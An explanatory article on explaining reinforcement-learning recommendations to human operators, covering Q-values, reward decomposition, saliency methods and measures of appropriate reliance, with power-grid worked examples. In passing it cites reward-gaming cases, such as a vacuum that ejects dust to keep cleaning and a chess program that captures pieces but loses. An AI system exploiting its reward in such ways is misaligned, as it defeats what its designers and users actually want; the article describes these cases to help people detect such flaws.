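# Explaining reinforcement-learning recommendations to human operators

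## What is there to explain in a reinforcement-learning recommendation?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total score. Researchers have used the method to master games and control complicated physical systems, and they are developing it for tasks such as planning medical treatment. In such work, a person often makes the final decision. This person, the operator, might be a control-room engineer or a doctor who receives the system's recommendation, decides whether to follow it, and is responsible for the outcome. Operators are usually experts in their own work but not in machine learning.

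Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator who cannot understand a reinforcement-learning system's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. An operator who only receives advice has a narrower but more frequent problem, which is to judge whether each recommendation is worth following. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps the operator judge this correctly.

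### The basic vocabulary

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, reduces every reinforcement-learning problem to three signals that pass between the learning system and its surroundings. The *state* is the description of the current situation that the system receives as input. On a power grid, it might include the load on each line, the output of each power station and a weather forecast. The *action* is the option the system chooses. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to each outcome, negative if it is a penalty, and the system learns to accumulate as much reward as it can.

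One of their examples is a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The state is a list of sensor readings and the ingredients in the vat, the action is a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is how fast the vat produces the chemical. States and actions can have any number of parts, but the reward is always a single number, so designers who also care about cost, safety and wear on the equipment have to include them all in that number.

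A *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of choosing each possible action in a given state. To compare actions, the system adds up rewards that arrive at different times, multiplying each reward by a *discount factor*, γ, once for every step into the future. The designers choose γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

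The *Q-value* puts these pieces together. It is the total future reward to expect if the system takes action *a* in state *s* now and follows its policy π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^{2}R_{t+3}+\dots \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\right]$$

𝔼 is an average over all possible futures, weighted by how likely each is. R with the subscript *t*+1 is the reward immediately after the action, the next R is the reward one step later, and so on. A system that uses Q-values recommends the action with the highest Q-value.

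### Act or wait

Take a control room in which one transmission line is running close to its limit. The operator can act now, by paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more, or can wait. Acting costs 2, in whatever unit the designers chose, and nothing later. Waiting costs nothing now, but at the next step the line overloads and the emergency measures cost 3. With a discount factor of 0.9:

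$$Q(\text{act})=-2+0.9\times 0=-2$$

$$Q(\text{wait})=0+0.9\times(-3)=-2.7$$

The system recommends acting because −2 is higher than −2.7. Acting looks worse if you consider only the present moment, because it incurs a penalty of 2 to relieve a line that is still within its limits.

The recommendation also depends on the discount factor, which no operator would see on a screen. If the same overload were four steps ahead instead of one, its weight would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the value of waiting would be roughly −1.97. The recommendation would then change to "wait", even though the costs were the same and the overload was just as certain.

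It also helps to know where a number like −2.7 comes from. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the system starts with an arbitrary guess and corrects it after every experience:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that followed, and α is a step size that sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the guess for waiting begins at 0, α is 0.5, and the system already values the overloaded state at −3. The guess moves to −1.35 after one experience of waiting and to −2.025 after two, and with repetition it approaches −2.7. The system keeps only this number, with no separate record of the overload that produced it or the cost of the emergency measures. A real grid has far too many states for a table of such numbers, so a neural network approximates them, which makes it even harder to trace where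 any one value came from.

### Why a classifier is easier to explain

Most methods for explaining machine learning were developed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as photographs that show a cracked insulator and photographs that don't. A policy resembles a classifier in that it takes in a list of features and outputs a single answer. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) note that researchers have applied several classifier methods to reinforcement learning with little change. They argue that these methods miss a lot, and the control-room example supports their argument.

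The recommendation is based on a predicted overload. The line is within its limits now, so an explanation that lists only present readings leaves out the reason for the recommendation.

Gajcin and Dusparic also look for causes in the past. In their example, a program moves around a grid of squares, picks up a coloured key and carries it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, which brings a small chance of a large penalty. One could explain a move to the right by saying that the program had earlier picked up the blue key, that it was heading for the blue lock, or that its reward favours speed over safety, and all three answers would be true. In the formal setting that Sutton and Barto describe, however, the state must already contain everything about the past that affects the future, so "is holding the blue key" is part of the present state. The history explains how that state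 came about, which an operator may well want to know, but the policy depends on it only through the state.

There is also often no correct answer to check a recommendation against. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and an engineer who doubts its verdict on the insulator can go and look at it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reinforcement-learning system never receives the correct action, only a reward that may be late, noisy or incomplete. The operator is in much the same position, because if she acts, she never sees what would have happened if she had waited. Suppose the predicted cost of 3 is an average of a 30% chance of an overload that costs 10 and a 70% chance of nothing. Acting is still the right advice by the system's own arithmetic, but seven times out of ten waiting would have had a lower cost. A single good or bad outcome is therefore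 weak evidence of whether the advice was sound.

The reward also needs explaining, because it is only the designers' approximation of what the operator wants. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and lose the game. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. In a control room, more ordinary mismatches are probably more common. If the designers counted switching costs and overloads but forgot the maintenance crew working beside a line, the system can compute every Q-value perfectly and still give advice that the operator should refuse. A classifier's labels can be badly chosen too, but a person can compare each label with the object it describes.

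### Three questions an operator may ask

"Why this recommendation?" can therefore mean several things, and an answer to one meaning may be useless for another.

**What in the situation mattered?** The answer identifies which parts of the state moved the system towards its recommendation. In the example, these would be the load on one line and perhaps the forecast, out of hundreds of readings. An operator who knows that the line's sensor is faulty would then have reason to doubt the recommendation. But a display that only highlights the line does not show what is at stake there, so it could accompany advice to act or advice to wait.

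**What did the designers train the system to gain?** This question is about the reward and its trade-offs, such as a certain cost of 2 now against a cost of 3 later. This is the question that would reveal the forgotten maintenance crew. Since the reward is a single number, answering the question usually means splitting that number into named parts such as cost and safety, a technique called reward decomposition.

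**What does the system predict will happen next?** In this example, it predicts an overload at the next step. Operators often know things about the near future that the state does not contain, for instance that a power station is about to come back from repair and will relieve the line. Acting is better only while the later cost is above 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.22. If such knowledge gives the operator good grounds to put that cost at 2 instead of 3, waiting is worth −1.8 and she should overrule the system.

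Researchers divide the field in similar ways, though none of their schemes matches the operator's questions exactly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts explanations into three groups: those that identify influential features, those that refer to past training or to components of the problem such as the reward, and those that illustrate long-term behaviour. Beechey and colleagues distinguish a system's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes.

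The last of these distinctions matters to an operator because a Q-value is an estimate. An explanation built from it describes what the system predicts, and the prediction may be wrong in exactly the cases where the advice is bad. Beechey and colleagues use the example of a car that follows road signs to show that a feature can decide a recommendation without affecting the result. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign explains the behaviour. But the left turn leads to the destination by a route of equal length, so the sign has no influence on the distance travelled. An operator who sees such a feature highlighted could easily mistake it for something important.

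### One decision or the whole policy

All three questions concern one recommendation at one moment. An operator may also want to know how the system behaves in general, such as when it tends to intervene and where it is weak. Specialists call an explanation of a single recommendation *local* and an explanation of general behavior *global*. In the act-or-wait example, the local explanation is "because the line will overload at the next step", and one rule describes the whole policy: act, at a cost of 2, whenever the predicted cost at the next step is above 2.22. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs, there may be no such short rule.

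Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy, and notes that the field has no agreed classification. Some policy-level methods show people selected moments instead of a rule. Gajcin and Dusparic describe one that picks the states with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values, on the reasoning that a mistake there would have serious consequences. The gap in the control room is 0.7, so the method would not select this moment if others had gaps of 50.

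Explanations of a single action and explanations of the whole policy are useful at different times. An operator responding to an alarm needs to know why the system recommends a particular action. An explanation of the policy is more useful beforehand, in training, because it lets her notice when a recommendation is unusual for that policy. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) cites a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people tended to favour explanations of the policy over explanations of a single action, but the explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them catch mistakes.

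### What it means to rely on advice well

*Overreliance* is following a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance* means following recommendations when they are correct and rejecting them when they are wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. It is one cause of overreliance, as are lack of knowledge and lack of time.

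Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure these things, most of which asked people for a decision before they saw the advice and again afterwards. The informative cases are those in which the person and the system disagree at the start:

| Operator's first judgement | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
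| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance on the system |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance on oneself |

When a person's initial decision already matches the advice, her final decision is much weaker evidence of whether she relied on it. An older measure counts overreliance whenever the final decision matches wrong advice, even if she had made the same mistake before seeing it.

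Agreement, the share of cases in which people follow the advice, and the accuracy of their final decisions are easier to measure, but neither can replace this table. Suppose a system gives 100 act-or-wait recommendations, of which 90 are right. One operator accepts all of them. A second rejects all 10 bad ones but also 10 of the good ones. Both make 90 correct decisions, so their accuracy is the same even though the first caught no errors and the second caught all of them. Agreement is 100% for the first and 80% for the second, which makes the operator who caught nothing look like the better user of the system.

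Questionnaires about trust or satisfaction are an even less direct measure of whether people rely on advice appropriately. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice (a correlation of 0.425). The questionnaire was therefore a weak guide even to how often they followed the advice, regardless of whether they should have.

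An experiment's results can also look different when good and bad advice are analysed separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The setting also matters, because 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, who are not accountable for the outcome as an operator is.

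Every row of the table depends on whether the advice was right, which in reinforcement learning cannot be judged from the outcome of a single case. Experimenters can plant known errors in the advice, ask a panel of experts, or run both branches in a simulator and compare the totals. The simulator gives the cleanest comparison, but if the branches are scored with the designers' reward, advice will count as correct even where that reward omits something the operator was right to care about.

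## How can a recommendation be traced to the reward?

A Q-value is a single total, so an operator who sees −10 beside one action and −14 beside another can tell which one the system ranks higher, but not whether the gap comes from money, safety or something else. Designers usually write the reward as a sum of several items, such as a charge for fuel and a penalty for each overload. In ordinary training, the system receives only the sum. With reward decomposition, it receives each item labelled and learns to predict each one separately.

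### One Q-function for each part of the reward

The technique is older than its use in explanations. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) is about designing a complex program from simpler ones, each with its own reward and Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of sum to explain decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) corrected a flaw in how earlier systems learned the parts of the sum. It also added an action's disadvantages to the explanations.

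The designers start by choosing a set of reward types, *C*. At every step the system receives one number for each type, and these numbers add up to the ordinary reward:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)$$

The system then learns a separate Q-function for each type. The value Q_c(s,a) is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type *c*. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

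$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The system still recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose a control room has a heavily loaded line and two ways to relieve it. The operator can switch a substation, which means reconnecting the lines inside it so that power takes a different route, or can redispatch generation, which is the technical term for paying power stations to change their output, as in the earlier example. The designers have named four reward types, all of them penalties:

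| | Overload | Cost | Wear | Blackout risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the substation | −2 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −10 |
| Redispatch generation | −5 | −6 | 0 | −3 | −14 |
| Difference | +3 | +5 | −3 | −1 | +4 |

The bottom row is the explanation. For each type, it gives the advantage of the recommended action over the alternative:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Erwig and colleagues call this list of differences a *reward difference explanation* and draw it as a chart with one bar for each type. Here the chart would show the operator that switching is better mainly because it is cheaper, even though it causes more wear and a slightly higher risk of a blackout. She could not have learned this from the two totals alone.

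Their demonstration used a program that collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. They gave each of the eight fruits its own reward type and added a ninth for lightning. The ordinary Q-values showed that the best move was to the right, but not which fruit the program was heading for or whether lightning affected the choice. The bars showed that one fruit's advantage of 0.14 was enough to justify moving right instead of left, because the disadvantages totaled about 0.12.

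### The shortest explanation that justifies the ranking

Four bars are easy to read, but a real reward can have many more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a program for the computer game Dota 2 whose reward has over 10 types. They therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which names the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, and then the fewest disadvantages that show why all of those advantages were needed. The algorithm has four steps:

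1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. In the example, wear and blackout risk give a disadvantage of 3 + 1 = 4.
2. Take the positive differences from largest to smallest until their sum is greater than the disadvantage. Cost is the largest at 5, which is already more than 4, so the list of advantages contains only cost.
3. Add up the advantages on that list again, but leave out the smallest. Since cost is the only one, the result is 0.
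4. Take the negative differences from largest to smallest until their total size is greater than the result of step 3. Wear, at 3, is more than 0, so the list of disadvantages contains only wear.

The explanation is therefore "cost, despite wear". If every difference were positive, the recommended action would be better in every respect, so both lists would be empty.

The calculation is correct, but the explanation leaves out blackout risk, which may be what the operator cares about most. It is "sufficient" only in that it proves switching has the higher total under the designers' weights. It does not show whether the operator should accept those weights.

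The result also depends on how the designers divided up the reward. Suppose they had recorded cost as two types, fuel and fees, with differences of +3 and +2. The two actions are the same, and their totals are still −10 and −14. But no single advantage now exceeds 4, so step 2 selects overload and fuel, which add up to 6. Step 3 leaves 3. Wear is exactly 3, which isn't enough, so step 4 has to add blackout risk. The operator now reads about blackout risk because of how the designers recorded cost. A simple precaution would be to display certain bars, such as blackout risk, whatever the algorithm selects.

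Erwig and colleagues had defined an earlier version that includes only advantages. They computed it for every pair of actions in the fruit grid, and in the vast majority of cases one reward type was enough, which makes the explanations very short. But an operator looking for a reason to reject a recommendation needs to see its disadvantages, and the earlier version would have shown her only that switching is cheaper.

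### Using the bars to disagree

The full set of bars lets the operator test the recommendation against her own priorities. If she thinks that blackout risk should count *w* times as much as the designers decided, the advantage of switching becomes:

$$3+5-3-w\times 1=5-w$$

At *w* = 5 the two actions tie, each with a total of −26. If she thinks blackout risk deserves more than five times its present weight, she should redispatch. This threshold is much more useful to her than the overall gap of 4, because she can judge whether a factor of five is reasonable. If she would at most double the weight, she and the designers agree on what to do in this case, even though they disagree about the weights.

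However, the calculation assumes that the policy the system learned under the designers' weights will make all later decisions. That assumption is right if the operator overrules the system once and follows its advice afterwards. The calculation doesn't show how the system would behave if the designers retrained it on her weights.

With a weight of six, the old values give −30 for switching and −29 for redispatching, so redispatching is slightly better. But a system trained on the new weights might also choose differently after switching. For example, it might start a reserve power station, which adds 2 to the cost and halves the predicted blackout penalty from 4 to 2. Switching would then be worth −2 − 3 − 3 − (6 × 2) = −20. If the reserve station would not help after redispatching, the retrained system would still recommend switching. The operator's objection to the weights would be justified,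 but correcting them would not change the recommendation as she expected.

### How training can produce misleading bars

The bars also have to describe the policy the system actually follows, and not every training method achieves this. An obvious approach is to train each part independently, as though it were the only reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested one such method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA).

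An example with two parts shows the flaw. Suppose that at the next step the system can either leave a line overloaded, at no cost but with an overload penalty of 10, or relieve it, at a cost of 4 and with no overload. The cost part predicts 0 because it is calculated as if the system will leave the line overloaded, and the overload part predicts 0 because it is calculated as if the system will relieve it. The total is 0, although the best available outcome is −4. No single policy could produce both bars, although each would be correct for some policy.

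On a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, this error made the HRA program stand directly below the treasure and walk into a wall until time ran out. The separate Q-values showed that this happened because, for every move that kept the game going, the program predicted it would still collect some gold as well as the treasure. Stepping onto the treasure would end the game. Russell and Zimdars had already found in 2003 that independent Q-learning of this kind leads to worse behaviour overall.

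They found that another learning rule, Sarsa, avoids the problem because it updates every part according to the action the whole system takes next. But during training the system takes some actions at random to explore, and the values also include the consequences of those actions. In a control room, the blackout bar could include blackouts that occur only because the training program sometimes opened a breaker at random.

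Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, came across this effect in a strategy game they had built for an experiment with lay people. The bars showed large predicted penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies. Yet the finished policy never seemed to attack a friendly unit when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced the false predictions to the random actions in training.

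Juozapaitis and colleagues solve both problems with a rule that first finds the best next action for the total and then updates every part using that same action:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a')$$

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left(r_c+\gamma Q_c(s',a^{+})-Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

Each part provably reaches its correct value if the system stores its values in a table and gets enough experience of every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the cliff grid, which was small enough to calculate the true values, a neural version of the rule ended up with almost no error. The Sarsa version did equally well, while HRA's errors remained large.

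Nobody can calculate the true values for a national power grid, so the bars there are estimates. Their errors can cancel out. If the overload bar is 2 too low and the cost bar is 2 too high, the total and the recommendation are still right, but the operator sees the wrong reason for the recommendation. A long record of good advice is therefore weak evidence that the bars are accurate. The bars for the rejected action may be the least reliable, because a system usually has less data on actions it seldom takes.

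Even a person who knows nothing about training can spot some errors. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA predicted large positive values for reward types that could only be penalties. They traced this to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the neural network, which produced small positive errors that later updates amplified. An operator in a control room could make the same check, since wear can only be a penalty and a positive bar for it would indicate an error.

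Correct bars can also expose a questionable reward. In the same simulation, a safe landing earned 100 points and a crash lost 100, but the designers had added *shaping rewards*, smaller rewards along the way that help a program learn faster. The program earned them for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Even near the ground, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined which engine the program fired. It still landed safely. Juozapaitis and colleagues found these things as specialists examining their own programs, so the case studies don't show whether an operator would have noticed them.

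### Counting events instead of points

An operator may find a bar of −2 hard to interpret because the designers invented the unit. An earlier paper, *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009), proposed explanations that count events. Its method uses a Markov decision process, a formal model that lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each result and the reward. From this model, the method calculates how many times each outcome should occur if the system takes the recommended action and then follows the best policy. The value of the action is the sum of these expected counts, each multiplied by the reward for its outcome.

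If each overload carries a penalty of 10, the −2 in the table corresponds to 0.2 expected overloads after switching, and the −5 to 0.5 after redispatching. Khan and colleagues insert such numbers into sentence templates. Here the operator would read that switching is likely to lead to an overload about 0.2 times, which is lower than for any other action. They use a plainer sentence when the recommended action doesn't have a clear lead, which their implementation defines as a factor of two.

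These numbers are easier to relate to than points, but they can mislead because discounting gives later events less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, an overload certain to happen in ten steps counts as only about 0.35 of an overload. Khan and colleagues accept that a user may need this explained.

Their method also selects the shortest sufficient set of sentences, but its standard is stricter than that of Juozapaitis and colleagues. The set must prove that the recommended action is better than *every* alternative, whereas a set of reward bars compares only two actions. The method also assigns the lowest possible reward to every omitted outcome, so the proof holds even if they are all as bad as the model allows. This stricter standard usually makes the explanation longer.

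Khan and colleagues tried the method on two problems. One system advised students at the University of Waterloo on which courses to take, based on the records of 14,000 undergraduates. Of 182 explanations, 134 needed one sentence and 48 needed two, out of a possible four. The other system guided people with dementia through washing their hands, and its explanations were meant for their caregivers. Those explanations needed two to six sentences out of a possible 19. They point out that a long explanation indicates that at least one other action is nearly as good.

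Erwig and colleagues object that the method effectively treats every state as a separate reward component, which would restrict it to small problems. This is true of the basic version, but Khan and colleagues also describe a version that groups all the states with the same value for a named part of the reward, which reduced the handwashing problem to 19 terms. A more serious obstacle is that the method needs explicit probabilities for what each action will lead to, and many reinforcement-learning systems learn from experience without estimating these probabilities.

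### Showing when the rewards arrive

The blackout bar of −4 doesn't show the operator whether the danger is in the next ten minutes or during the evening peak. *Temporal reward decomposition* splits the Q-value by time, so the system predicts the reward at each future step instead of only the discounted sum of these rewards. For the earlier choice between acting and waiting, a chart of these predictions would show that the system recommends accepting a loss of 2 now to avoid a loss of 3 one step later.

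The timing matters to an operator who knows that a power station will return from repair in two steps, because the station can prevent a loss at step four but not one at step one. The total alone doesn't show her which case she faces. If the chart showed each loss with and without discounting, she could also see how much the discount factor matters.

A chart over time doesn't identify the cause of a loss, so it works best with named reward types. But four types over 20 steps make 80 numbers for each action, which is a lot to read. Each number is also an average, so it doesn't distinguish a sure loss from a small chance of a larger one, and an operator might prepare for these differently.

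### Experiential explanations

Reward decomposition normally requires designers to change how the system learns its Q-values. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) leave the main system unchanged and train an additional model, called an *influence predictor*, for each source of reward. Each predictor learns from the same experiences as the main system but has no effect on its choices.

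In their first experiment, a predictor learned according to this rule:

$$U_c(s,a)=|r_c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

The vertical bars mean that the predictor uses the size of a reward but not its sign. A high value near a staircase, for example, means that the staircase has a strong influence there.

To get an explanation, the person first suggests a different action. The system then simulates both its own choice and the person's suggestion, and compares the average influence of each reward source along the two paths. It gives the result as a one-sentence explanation, for example that the suggested route passes close to dangerous obstacles and the chosen route is safer. This answers the question "why not what I expected?", which an operator who disagrees with a recommendation is likely to ask.

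Each predictor in the formula learns independently to estimate the largest future value of its own reward source, which is also what made HRA's bars misleading. The predictor for a staircase therefore estimates how quickly the program *could* reach the stairs if it headed straight for them, whereas a reward bar estimates how much harm to expect under the actual policy. An influence is closer to a measure of exposure to a hazard, and an operator shouldn't read it as the probability of an accident.

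Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the main system. When they subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones and chose the action with the highest result, they got the system's own action 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong, and above 90% where the influences were stronger still. In a second, more complex game, where they used a different training method, the combined predictions differed from the system's own values by about 3% on average.

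They also ran a study with 81 people recruited online. Each person watched a program on a grid and predicted whether it would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but the participants didn't know which. The researchers arranged the first round so that every prediction was wrong, then showed each person one of three kinds of explanation or none. The participants then made two more predictions, during which the dangerous colour stayed the same.

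Of those who saw experiential explanations, 85.7% got both predictions right, compared with 55% of those who saw only the correct answer, a statistically significant difference. The figure was 66.7% for those who saw the average Q-value of each path and 63.2% for those who saw a heatmap of values across the grid. The experiential explanations' lead over these two groups was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 20 people, so the lead over the Q-value group was just four people (18 of 21 versus 14 of 21).

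The comparison was also somewhat favourable to the new method. Participants in the Q-value group read that one path averaged 9.85 and the other 9.69, without being told what the numbers meant, while the experiential explanation named the dangerous colour. No group saw reward bars with named types, so the study cannot separate the benefit of influence predictors from the benefit of naming the hazard. Participants rated the experiential explanations highest on average for everything except trust. The task was to predict a program's next move, which is a different skill from recognising bad advice, though easier to measure.

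### What the reward leaves out

All of these methods divide up an existing reward, and some rewards contain very little that can be divided by type. A system that recommends treatment for sepsis, for example, may learn mainly from whether the patient survived. The explanation then has only one bar, which shows that one treatment has a higher predicted chance of survival than another. A doctor would want to know whether this is because of blood pressure, kidney function or the risk of fluid overload, but the reward has no separate parts for these. The designers could add intermediate rewards for them, but that would change what the system is trained to achieve, and the lunar lander example shows that such additions can easily dominate.

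The maintenance crew that the designers forgot in the earlier example is a harder problem, because the chart can't include a bar for a penalty that doesn't exist. An operator who sees the full list of reward types might notice that crew safety is missing, which is a good reason to show her the list. She is less likely to notice with the minimal sufficient explanation, which also leaves out blackout risk. The two omissions look the same on the screen, although blackout risk is missing because other differences were enough to justify the ranking, and the crew is missing because the system has never received any information about them.

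Names can also hide what a measure leaves out. A bar labelled "wear" might reflect how often a switch operates but not how old it is. An operator who sees the bar might reasonably assume that the system assesses wear the way she would.

Some research tries to detect such gaps automatically. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns its reward from people who guide it by hand. The task is to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person wants the cup to stay upright, close to the table and away from both a laptop and other people, and the reward is a weighted sum of these four *features*. But people find it difficult to attend to all four at once. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about that distance or was concentrating on the cup.

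Their model of the demonstrations makes the ambiguity precise. The probability that a person demonstrates a particular path τ is proportional to:

$$\exp\left(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here φ measures a feature along the path, such as distance from the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how much attention she paid to it. If β is 0 for the laptop, its θ drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations would look the same however much she cared. Merker and colleagues compare the variation in each feature with simulated demonstrations by people who were and weren't paying attention to it. The robot then names the feature the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations.

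They tested whether naming the feature helps, using 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave additional demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after the robot named the neglected feature. They measured the quality of the learned reward on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best paths in the test set. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people watched the robot's attempt.

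Much of this gain came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. When it had named the laptop, it gave the demonstrations extra weight for that feature, on the assumption that people were concentrating on it. Without this weighting, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting under all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant.

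The participants' accounts are more relevant to an operator. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported focusing on it. After watching the robot's attempt, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told them all four goals in advance. The study had only 12 participants, so it only tentatively suggests that watching a system's behaviour is a poor way to find out what is missing from its reward.

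The study addresses only part of the problem of omitted rewards. The researchers supplied the list of possible features, and in the user study they ensured that the robot always named the right one. The participants were also teaching the robot rather than deciding whether to follow its advice. A similar method could warn an operator that a grid system has learned too little about crew safety, but only if someone had already put crew safety on the list.

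## How can a recommendation be traced to the situation?

Reward bars can show the operator that the system recommends switching the substation because it predicts lower costs and fewer overloads, but they don't show which readings led to that prediction. If a reading comes from a faulty meter, the bars will look just as convincing. Researchers find out what a recommendation depends on by changing the state and checking whether the recommendation changes.

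### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is *perturbation*. It changes one input in the current state, runs the trained system on the altered state, and compares the new Q-values with the old ones. The more they differ, the more important the input is. The method needs no retraining and no knowledge of the neural network's internals.

In the substation example, switching has a lead of 4 over redispatching. Suppose the designers try a lower flow on the loaded line and, separately, a different wind forecast:

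| | Switch | Redispatch | Lead of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual readings | −10 | −14 | +4 |
| Lower line flow | −9 | −8 | −1 |
| Different wind forecast | −10.5 | −14 | +3.5 |

With the lower flow, the lead falls by 5 and the system would recommend redispatching instead. With the other forecast, the lead falls by only 0.5 and the recommendation stays the same. The recommendation therefore depended on the line flow, so an operator who doubts the data should check the flow meter before the forecast.

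This comparison is fair only if the two changes are about equally drastic. A 2% change in the forecast will seem to matter little next to a one-third cut in the flow reading, so the designers have to decide what counts as an ordinary change for each input.

### Keeping only what matters to the chosen action

The result also depends on which Q-values the method compares. An early formula by Iyer and colleagues uses only the recommended action, written â:

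$$S=Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s',\hat a)$$

For the line flow this gives −10 − (−9) = −1, and for the wind forecast it gives 0.5. Although the flow reversed the recommendation, it looks only twice as important as the forecast because most of its effect was on redispatching.

The formula can also make an input look too important. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two black pieces. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing the queen makes every white move worse, so the formula marks it as important. The paper's method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is designed to keep only the inputs that matter specifically to the chosen action.

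SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much of its share the recommended action loses:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

If a change lowers all the Q-values equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. This removes inputs like the queen. SARFA then calculates the shares again without the recommended action, to see whether the change also affected how the other actions compare with each other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures the difference between the two sets of shares and is 0 if they are identical. The final score combines the two parts:

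$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The score is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever either part is low. The substation example has only one alternative, so K is always 1. The lower flow reduces the share of switching from 0.98 to 0.27, which gives the line flow a score of 0.83, compared with 0.02 for the wind forecast.

The second part of the formula can mislead an operator. Suppose she can also wait, which has a Q-value of −16 at the actual flow but −5 at the lower flow. The flow now matters even more, since it determines whether she should act or wait, and lowering it cuts the share of switching from 0.98 to 0.02. Yet the flow's score drops from 0.83 to 0.52, because lowering the flow also reverses the order of the two alternatives to switching. The score also depends on the designers' choice of unit. If every Q-value in the two-action example were a tenth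 as large, the flow would score 0.22.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 skilled chess players, who solved 72% with SARFA's highlights and 57% with none. With highlights from two earlier methods they solved 41% and 25%, so a poor saliency map may be worse than none. The highlights came from Stockfish, which plays far better than the participants, so they worked as hints towards a good move, but an operator also needs to recognise a bad one.

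### Sharing the credit among inputs

Perturbing one input at a time can miss effects that inputs have together. Suppose that lowering the flow and changing the forecast at the same time takes the lead from 4 to −2.5, a fall of 6.5. The separate changes explain only 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 of it. *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game, account for the whole amount:

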